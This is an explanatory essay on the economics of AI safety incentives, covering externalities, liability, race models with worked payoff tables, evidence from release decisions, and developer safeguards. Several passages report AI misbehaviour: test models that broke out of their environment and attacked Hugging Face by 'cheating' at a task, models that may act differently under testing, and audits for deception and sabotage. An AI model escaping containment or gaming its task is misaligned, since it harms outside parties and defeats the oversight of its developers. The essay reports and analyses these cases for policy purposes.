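# Changing the incentives for safety in generative AI: safeguards for companies and governments

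## Generative AI, its harms and the case for acting early

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video, code or actions in response to a request. For example, ChatGPT can write a letter, and a coding system can make a repair by editing a programmer's files and running the program. Each product uses a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that computers have gradually adjusted using huge amounts of data, a process called training. The company that trains a model is its developer, and a company that builds the model into a product or service is a deployer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is both. A software firm that pays to use OpenAI's model to summarise patients' notes for hospitals would be only a deployer.

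Developers and deployers both decide how much to spend on safeguards, meaning measures that make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. The company spends money and often time on these safeguards, but in many cases the harm they prevent would have fallen on somebody else. Disclosure laws, liability, insurance and most other proposals for making AI companies more careful are attempts to narrow this gap between those who pay for safeguards and those who benefit from them.

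### Who makes the models and how they earn money

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, uses the term "foundation model" for a costly general-purpose model on which others can build many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. Its March 2025 examples came from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. The list is short because these models are expensive to develop. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

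OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Roughly half came from businesses, many of which connect their own software to OpenAI's models and pay by the amount they use. The other half came from consumers, through subscriptions and advertising. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of whom pay. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies much more on business customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), which draws on the company's share prospectus, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by use.

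According to the same prospectus, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in those six months on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing for the research and development of future models. It has also promised cloud companies at least $475 billion for computing power. It must pay much of that however little its customers use, and many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. A developer in that position has spent most of the money before the first sale, and each month of delay is a month without revenue to offset that spending. Competition from rivals adds to the pressure, and the economics of racing needs separate treatment.

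### Three kinds of harm

Generative AI can harm its users and the people its content depicts. For example, a teenager might upload a classmate's photograph to an image generator and get back a sexual picture of the classmate. A second kind of harm occurs when criminals or states misuse a system that works as its maker designed it. Bengio and colleagues review AI companies' security analyses, which indicate that criminals and groups with ties to governments already use AI tools in cyberattacks.

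The third kind is harm from systems that act against their developers' intentions. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts how the models broke out of the test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the security researcher Alan Woodward rejected the word "rogue", which many headlines had used. He said the system had a task to do and cheated to do it. This explanation is hardly more reassuring, because developers routinely give their systems tasks.

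Bengio and colleagues sort risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Who gets hurt matters more for a company's incentives. A user who receives bad advice can cancel a subscription, but harm can also fall on third parties, such as the classmate in the picture, who never had a subscription, and Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test.

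### Why the company may not pay for prevention

Economists call such costs externalities, meaning that they fall on people other than those who chose to cause them and were paid for doing so. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images made without consent. The maker of the image tool earns a fee, but the price of the tool does not reflect the psychological and social damage to the person in the image. The first edition of their review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compares such harms to those from pollution and tobacco.

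Some externalities weaken the motive to take care more than others. Bengio and colleagues single out harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. In an invented example, a developer could spend $2 million on a safeguard that would prevent $10 million of harm. It would buy the safeguard if it had to pay for all the harm. But if half the harm falls on people who each lose too little to complain, the developer's bill drops to $5 million. If the remaining victims can trace only half of their losses to the developer, the bill drops to $2.5 million. If the bill also arrives ten years later, a company that discounts future money at 10% a year would treat it as about $960,000 today. The safeguard would then look like a loss of about $1 million to the developer, although society as a whole would gain $8 million from it.

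Harms from generative AI are often widely spread, delayed and hard to trace. A few models underlie applications in health care, finance and education, so one fault can do a little damage in very many places. Some harms appear only after months of real use. Tracing a harm to its cause is hard because researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and because responsibility is split among the developer, the firm that built the application, the firm that runs it and the user. The developer also holds much of the evidence.

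Splitting development from deployment can also weaken the incentive to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model of one developer that supplies several competing firms. Competition generally pushes these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The developer knows the AI model best but may have the weakest incentive and spend too little, because it does not collect the full value that its safety work creates for others.

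Companies also have incentives to make AI safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) starts from a generally accepted point in the economics of product safety: markets reward safe products, because dangerous ones reduce a company's sales, damage its reputation, and invite regulation and lawsuits. Business customers who can leave at short notice add real pressure. Some developers have also taken on legal duties. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. However, this duty doesn't specify how much weight each set of interests should get, and customers mainly punish failures that hurt them.

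Nobody has measured the resulting shortfall in safety spending well, and any estimate of its size would be close to guesswork. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and based its concern on economic theory and evidence from other industries. Tsoy's contribution is also theoretical. The direction of the effect is still well supported, at least for harms to third parties.

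### Acting before the harm and after it

Governments can address this gap before harm occurs by requiring testing, setting technical standards or making release depend on official approval. They can also address it afterwards by allowing victims to sue and regulators to impose fines.

The second group also works in advance. In the invented example, the developer skipped the safeguard because it expected to bear less than $1 million of a $10 million harm. If it expected a court to charge it the full amount promptly, it would buy the safeguard before anyone got hurt. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* argues that companies will spend too little on safety where costs to consumers do not come back to them as lost revenue, lost reputation, fines or successful lawsuits. A damages award comes too late to prevent the injury that led to it, but it can prevent others by prompting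 companies that read about the case to reconsider whether a safeguard is worth buying.

An advantage of liability is that the government doesn't need to know which safeguard is best, because the developer knows its own system and can look for the cheapest way to avoid paying damages. But the threat is believable only if victims can identify the responsible company and prove their case, and the company still has the money to pay. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law would let victims of AI harms do the first two. After a large enough catastrophe, the company would also be unable to pay in full.

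Rules that apply before harm occurs are especially attractive where the harm would be irreversible, because they don't depend on a victim's lawsuit, but they work only if somebody knows what to look for. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment on language models that were given extra training to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. David Janků's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, lists other ways in which testing before release can miss the danger. Retraining can strip out a model's safety training for as little as $200. A sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave differently in it. Thieves might steal a model that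 its developer had judged too dangerous to release. Janků concludes that testing before release is necessary but not sufficient, and that states should define which systems are too risky to develop at all.

The Hugging Face breach gives that argument some support. It happened during a test rather than in customer use, so a check that applies only at release would come at the wrong time. But a rule against developing certain systems requires even more foresight than a test, because the regulator must judge a system that does not yet exist.

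### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the same difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can still steer a technology while it is young, but too little is known about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are plain, businesses, habits and other technologies have grown up around it, and control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

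People who want governments to act early argue that acting too late is harder to undo than acting needlessly. A legislature can repeal a needless rule, but it cannot recall a model once strangers have copies of it, as Meta found when its LLaMA model leaked. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that in systems where one failure sets off others, early intervention based on little information may prevent the harm, while a later, better-informed intervention may no longer work. On this view, governments have to weigh what they would learn by waiting against the options they would lose.

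The period in which generative AI is easy to steer also seems to be passing quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and late August. Major laws take years to draft and put into effect, while the best systems improve from month to month, so a government that waits until the harm is beyond dispute will deliver its rule years later. Governments can act early and still rely on evidence. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should also use modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies, and they cite the internet, where early design choices shaped what was possible for decades.

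Those who would wait dispute that early mistakes are easy to correct. Rules become entrenched just as technologies do. Companies organise themselves around a rule, and those that have paid to comply may come to favour it because it makes it harder for newcomers to compete. Sensible rules can also become outdated quickly. Several AI governance schemes decide which models need scrutiny by the amount of computing used in training. Developers then found ways to make models more capable by using more computing when they answer, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may undermine such thresholds. A legislature that had written a training threshold into statute would have been regulating by the wrong measure.

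*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance by Winter and Bullock, raises what may be the most awkward objection to precaution: because it rests on uncertainty about the risks, it gives little guidance on what to regulate. Strict rules may also push development to countries with less oversight and delay benefits. A patient who dies because a drug arrived two years late is as much a third party as the classmate in the picture, though this kind of harm is less likely to draw complaints. Tort, contract and criminal law already apply to AI companies while lawmakers wait, and each case and incident adds to what lawmakers know.

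Which argument is stronger depends on the harm. Bengio and colleagues regard the harm from sexual images made without consent as well documented, although systematic figures on how common it is remain scarce. The case for waiting therefore offers little reason to delay action on these images, though it still bears on how to act. For severe risks from frontier models, the disagreement is largely about whether small accidents will come before large ones. If they do, governments can learn from incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, whose immediate consequences were limited, and tighten the rules as they go. If the first serious failure is also a very large one, governments cannot learn this way before it happens. The breach shows that small accidents can come first, but one case is not enough to show that they always will.

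Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling list remedies that include keeping several technical options open, favouring technologies that tolerate error, and making decisions that people can later correct. Winter and Bullock apply a similar idea to government. They would hold off on heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well through reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, definitions that officials can update without a new statute, and staff who can test frontier models. They write that if capacity-building begins only when risks and benefits are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have ..."

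This is the most persuasive of the positions, partly because it requires little. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible. That is plausible for reporting but less so for the mandatory testing they also propose, since a test that delays a release costs the developer revenue. Giving a ministry better information also leaves the developer's own incentives mostly unchanged. A company that must report a danger, but would still pay for only a tenth of the damage, has a reason to disclose the danger but only slightly more reason to prevent it.

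## Why competition discourages spending on safety

A developer that expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes has a weak reason to prevent that harm. Competition can weaken that reason further, because a developer that spends months on safety may lose customers to one that does not. Competition can also strengthen that reason if customers prefer the safer product. Economists have modelled both effects, and a small invented example makes most of their results easier to follow.

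### A worked example

Two firms share a market worth 100. Each must decide whether to release its next system carefully or hastily, and care costs 10. If both firms make the same choice, they take 50 each. If only one is hasty, it reaches customers first and takes 30 from its careful rival, so the hasty firm gets 80 and the careful one gets 20. Each hasty release also causes expected harm of 60 to other people. The firm responsible pays a share λ of that harm, through damages, fines or lost reputation. The table gives one firm's profit, and the same table applies to the other.

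| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 40 | 10 |
| Firm is hasty | 80 − 60λ | 50 − 60λ |

A firm that switches from care to haste saves the 10 that care costs and gains 30 in sales, either by taking them from a careful rival or by no longer losing them to a hasty one. It gains 40 in total but bears its share of the harm, 60λ. Haste is therefore more profitable as long as λ is below 2/3, whatever the rival does.

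If the two firms could decide together, they would ignore the 30, because sales that one takes from the other add nothing to their joint profit. They would compare the 10 that care costs with 60λ and choose care if λ exceeded 1/6.

When firms bear less than 1/6 of the harm, both prefer that both hurry, so an agreement to be careful would achieve nothing. Between 1/6 and 2/3, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would earn more if both were careful, but each earns more by being hasty, so both hurry. Above 2/3, each firm earns more by being careful, whatever its rival does. Care benefits society in every case, since it costs 10 and prevents harm of 60. A firm with no rival would be careful once it bore 1/6 of the harm, but competition raises the necessary share to 2/3.

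Suppose λ is 0.25. If both firms are careful, each earns 40, and if both are hasty, each earns 35. If only one is hasty, it earns 65 and the careful firm earns 10. A firm therefore earns 25 more by being hasty, whatever its rival does. A fine of 25 on each hasty release would exactly cancel this gain, as would a subsidy of 25 for each careful release or a cut in the speed advantage from 30 to 5.

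| One firm's profit at λ = 0.25 | Careful, rival careful | Hasty, rival careful | Careful, rival hasty | Hasty, rival hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 40 | 65 | 10 | 35 |
| Fine of 25 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Subsidy of 25 | 65 | 65 | 35 | 35 |
| Speed advantage cut to 5 | 40 | 40 | 35 | 35 |

Each measure leaves the firm indifferent between haste and care, so a slightly stronger one would make it choose care. The subsidy has to be 25, although care costs only 10, because it must also make up for lost sales. If both firms took it, the public would pay 50. A fine costs the public little if it works, but firms must expect to pay it. If regulators caught only one hasty release in five, the fine would have to be 125. Cutting the speed advantage requires no payment, but someone has to find a way to do it.

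The 30 is the most important number here and the hardest to measure in a real market. It is based on the assumption that customers do not notice whether a firm is careful, or do not mind if it isn't. If they preferred the careful firm, rushing would be less of an advantage and might become a disadvantage. Much of the disagreement about competition and safety is about how large this number is and whether it is positive or negative.

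### The collective-action problem

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield gave an early statement of the problem for AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Askell and Brundage summarised the paper with Jack Clark in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which describes companies that would all prefer to compete by offering safe systems but rush because they fear that others will beat them to market. Askell, Brundage and Clark use "cooperation" to mean taking appropriate precautions, so companies can cooperate and still compete for customers.

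They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and most of them correspond to entries in the payoff table. A larger shared benefit from safety raises the 40 that careful firms earn together. Lower exposure raises the 10 that a careful firm earns against a hasty one. A lower advantage from defecting reduces the 65 that a hasty firm earns against a careful one, and a larger shared loss from failures reduces the 35 that hasty firms earn together. Their example of a shared loss is the accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged trust in every nuclear operator. The American nuclear industry then set up and funded its own private regulator.

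The remaining condition is trust that other companies will reciprocate. Trust alone would not help the firms in the worked example, because at λ = 0.25 a firm that is certain its rival will be careful still gains 25 by being hasty. Trust helps when a firm would be careful if it knew its rival would be too. Whether AI developers are in that position depends on the details of the market.

### Races for a single prize

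*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that only one team can win. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

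Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes the team's own victory more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε times its chance of winning, 1/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so each team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if the figure exceeds 1. When the chosen level is below full safety, doubling the number of teams halves it.

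Armstrong and colleagues then let teams learn their own capabilities, and finally everybody's. With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how capable they and their rivals are increases the danger because it gives some teams a reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This result counts against the hope that more openness between developers would make the race less dangerous, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

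Adding teams can reduce the danger instead of increasing it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the chance of disaster falls from about 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The teams in this model race even though a disaster would destroy everything they value, so more is needed than making them pay for harm to others. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that there is a single prize. That assumption suits a race to build an AI powerful enough to decide the contest. It fits the present market poorly, because several developers earn money at once and each can answer a rival's release with another a few weeks later.

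*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms competing for a prize, but the firms make a different choice. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of developing AGI first, while putting more into safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

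If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The economists also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

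In this model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Restricting a scarce input such as computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated market. It is hard for a firm to commit convincingly to going slowly, but a firm that does so gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

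### Whether fear of disaster stops the race

Theorists disagree about whether a large enough danger would stop the race without outside help, given that executives would suffer from a catastrophe too. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out when a player decides when to deploy, so making the catastrophe worse has no deterrent effect.

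*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a less bleak result. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the more capable system gets ahead of that research, both firms risk losing all future profits. Firms that are level with each other can both pause if their systems are only a little ahead of what is safe, but they race once that gap passes a certain size. They could also always race, even if safety research moves almost as fast as full-speed development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a study of the motives for racing, credits Fudenberg and Koh with showing that racing in this setting can continue endlessly if the risk is low, but not if it is high. They also find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, which means deliberately slowing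 the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

That last finding is in tension with the result that ignorance is safest. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once and cannot react to the others, so knowing about a close rival only gives it a reason to cut corners. When firms choose repeatedly, each can slow down on the condition that the other does too, but it needs to see whether the other has. The repeated version is closer to how developers behave, and it makes transparency look more useful than *Racing to the Precipice* suggests.

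The disagreement over fear depends on whether one firm's restraint reduces the danger. If a rival will build the same dangerous system anyway, a firm that holds back gives up the profit and barely lowers the risk. But if holding back substantially lowers the total risk, a firm that takes the danger seriously has a selfish reason to do so. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, challenges the usual description of the race and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The worked example allows for the same objection, because the dilemma disappears once a firm expects to bear more than two thirds of the harm from its own haste. An executive who expects to be among the victims might put the share that high, but one who thinks the danger is slight, or expects a rival to cause it anyway, would not.

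### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival

Most safety decisions are about when to make an ordinary release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release now or test for a period first. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, but a firm can withdraw an unsafe one only after it has done harm. Testing finds some faults without that harm. The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market afterwards. The paper gives several reasons for this advantage: early users supply data that improves the system, a better model helps its developer build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch once a system has learned their habits.

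An example with invented numbers shows how a race begins. Suppose two firms each develop a system with a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. A safe system earns 1 per period if it has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its developer 5. Testing finds every fault, and a firm that releases first keeps 80% of later sales. By the formulas of Choi and colleagues, the firms earn 0.40 each if both wait and 0.30 each if both release at once. A firm that releases alone earns 0.44 and leaves its rival with 0.16. Each firm therefore releases early whatever the other does, and both earn less than if they had waited. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as before, except that the speed advantage now comes from customers who stay with the first firm.

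If the faults in the two systems are unrelated, the result changes. When its rival waits, a firm earns 0.48 by waiting too and 0.47 by releasing alone. When its rival releases, the firm earns 0.38 by releasing too and 0.29 by waiting. It is therefore stable for both firms to wait or for both to release, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by fear of missing out. In this case, trust between the firms would help prevent the race, as Askell and her colleagues hoped.

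The race gets worse when firms' systems are similar, because if one system is safe, the others are more likely to be safe too. A firm whose system proves safe is then more likely to face a competitor later, so it gains more from having been first. Choi and colleagues consider this relevant to generative AI, where many products build on a few foundation models.

Similarity can also cause the opposite problem, in which each firm waits for the other to release even when their joint profits would be higher if they released. This may happen when testing finds few faults and the systems are alike, because a rival's release is then the best test available and the rival bears the cost. Among cases where an immediate release loses money on average, Choi and colleagues find that firms release prematurely at lower levels of risk and release early too rarely at higher ones. At still higher levels neither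 firm releases early, which is also what they would choose together.

A law that made companies pay the right amount for harm would not fully solve the problem. Even if it led a monopolist to choose the best release date for society, competition could still push two firms to release too soon. The model also assumes that a developer can end the damage by withdrawing a system, which is wrong for an open-weight system that others have already downloaded.

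### How markets can reward safety

In these race models, a firm cannot win customers by being careful. Tsoy allows for this possibility and studies businesses that buy access to a language model and compete with one another. A travel agency's chatbot, for example, might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. That would damage the agency's reputation, so the agency has a reason to pay for further safety training.

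Rivalry strengthens that reason. An agency with fewer costly accidents can serve more customers profitably, and some of those customers come from its competitors. They are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. Taking customers from rivals therefore rewards safety here, whereas it rewarded haste in the worked example. With five firms selling fairly similar products, and accidents that halve when safety data doubles, Tsoy's formulas imply that firms doing their own safety training will aim for about 50% more of it than would maximise the industry's profits.

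Even if firms spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits, an extra competitor can reduce that spending, because competition lowers profits and so reduces what a firm gains from avoiding accidents. Tsoy finds that stronger competition can lower total investment in safety, at least while there are few firms. When there are many, the developer may spend more, because its work improves every customer's product.

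The assumptions limit how widely Tsoy's result applies. Tsoy's model has only one developer, so it contains no race. Safety costs money but does not delay a release or make the product less useful. Accidents hurt the business that uses the AI model, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The result is therefore compatible with the race models, and market pressure of this kind does little to protect third parties.

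Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has created a strong incentive to build tools for alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developers intend. The main example is Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour from a model in realistic conversations. A separate model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said this gave researchers a measure they could steadily improve on. Misalignment scores fell considerably during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the models became more capable.

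An AI agent that deceives its user or sabotages a task is a defective product, and a developer that fixes the defect can sell more. Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies learn what is safe largely through trial and error. On that view, a developer that stops building also stops learning how to make its systems safe.

The evidence fits Rinehart's explanation but does not establish it. Scores could also have fallen because researchers cared about alignment, because the tools got better, or because regulators and journalists were watching. Rinehart notes that xAI competes in the same market and did not make the same progress, so competition evidently leaves a developer a good deal of room to choose. Audit scores also measure behaviour under audit, and a developer that trains towards a score may improve the score more than the behaviour. Rinehart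 accepts that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable, and the Hugging Face breach came three months after the article appeared.

### Evidence from release decisions

If competition makes developers less careful, this should show in how they handle testing before a release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That spring, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

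These cases show that some tests got shorter and some reports came late or not at all. They are weaker evidence about safety than they seem, because an automated test can cover more in a day than people cover in a month, and a developer may finish its tests on time but report them late. But outsiders cannot check either possibility until the report is published, and by then the system may have millions of users.

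The New York Times found more direct evidence in September 2026, in an investigation also published by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed senior executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company also failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

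This is unusually good evidence of time pressure because reporters saw the messages and the executives cited the schedule. The episode resembles a hypothetical case in OpenAI's own 2019 summary, in which a company that fears being beaten to market bets that limited internal testing will be enough.

Competition is only one possible cause of time pressure. A company may also set a release date because of a promise to customers, a product event or a need to raise money. Investors may matter as much as competitors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Altman evidently thought that a share sale could interfere with those decisions. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors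 at the same time.

Several people close to OpenAI blame competition for lapses in its security. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, cites five people who describe complaints about security that began before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some employees left meetings with OpenAI's leaders believing that the leaders cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". These are informed opinions about other people's motives, and some come from people who had argued with management and lost. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

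The employees also feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal OpenAI's technology. OpenAI would bear much of the loss from such a theft, so externalities cannot explain why it would neglect the risk. Either the value of speed outweighed a large private loss, as it does in the worked example whenever λ is below 2/3, or managers underestimated the danger. Managers could make that mistake even without a race, since young companies that grow very quickly often have poor security.

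Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, combines the two explanations. He describes OpenAI as a laboratory that expanded extremely fast over four years and put beating its competitors ahead of strengthening its infrastructure, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times investigation. The same summary reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their strongest systems left test environments and attacked other computers. The race models would predict similar failures at four rivals, but one would also expect them if all four were using similar technology that nobody yet knows how to contain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thinks OpenAI's poor controls and careless training were partly to blame, though he does not think much better of the other companies.

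A stronger test would compare the same developer's decisions when a rival was close behind and when none was, controlling for how dangerous each model seemed. This would require testing schedules and internal deadlines, which developers do not publish. The evidence so far supports the claim that release dates sometimes override safety concerns. It is plausible that competition sets those dates, and people inside the industry support this claim, but it rests partly on theory.

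OpenAI's response to the attack gives some support to the view that markets punish carelessness. In August 2026, the month after its models attacked Hugging Face, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. A spokesman said that it had also slowed some of its AI development. The likely damage to its reputation and to its dealings with customers and governments gave OpenAI reasons to act that the two employees' emails had not. But by then Hugging Face had suffered some of the harm.

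## Safeguards a developer can build and what they cost

Developers can choose among many safeguards with different drawbacks, although the worked example used a single cost of 10 for care. Some safeguards use extra computing power or make the model less capable. Others refuse customers who meant no harm or delay the release. Refusals and delays matter most to a firm with close rivals, because a customer who gets no answer can go elsewhere.

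### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can weaken a model's hacking skills by leaving examples of hacking out of its training data. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model scored 33%, so the new one improved by 48 points instead of 57.5, about a sixth less.

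This safeguard needs no computing after training and does not make the model refuse requests. But it also takes abilities away from honest users, since people who defend a network need many of the skills of people who attack it. Removal probably works best for specialised knowledge that a model cannot piece together from the rest of its training. It is poorly suited to hacking skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the hacking skill of its Claude Mythos Preview model as "a direct result" of a broader ability to understand and modify complex software. Removing that broader ability would leave a developer without a coding product to sell.

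### Testing for dangerous abilities

A developer can use tests to learn which other safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company tested Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and Astra might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested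 the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser and gained full control of the operating system, and OpenAI rated the model Critical.

Good tests of this kind soon stop being useful, and a low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model poorly. Testing can also cause harm, as it did when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Staff and computing are probably a small part of the burden on the developer. A bad result commits the developer to further safeguards and perhaps a delay, which gives a firm in a hurry a reason not to test too thoroughly.

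### Protecting the weights from theft

A model's parameters, also called its weights, are stored as files. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced stronger encryption of Astra's weights, restricted network access and isolated test environments. Isolation keeps thieves out and also keeps a model under test from reaching other companies' computers.

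No developer has put a dollar figure on this work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, a significant number of research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

Even perfect security for a model's weights would not stop a competitor from collecting the model's answers in large numbers and training its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic uses filters to detect such attempts, because a copy could reach the market without the original's safeguards. The copy would also compete with the original, so preventing it serves both the developer and the public.

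### Filters on requests and answers

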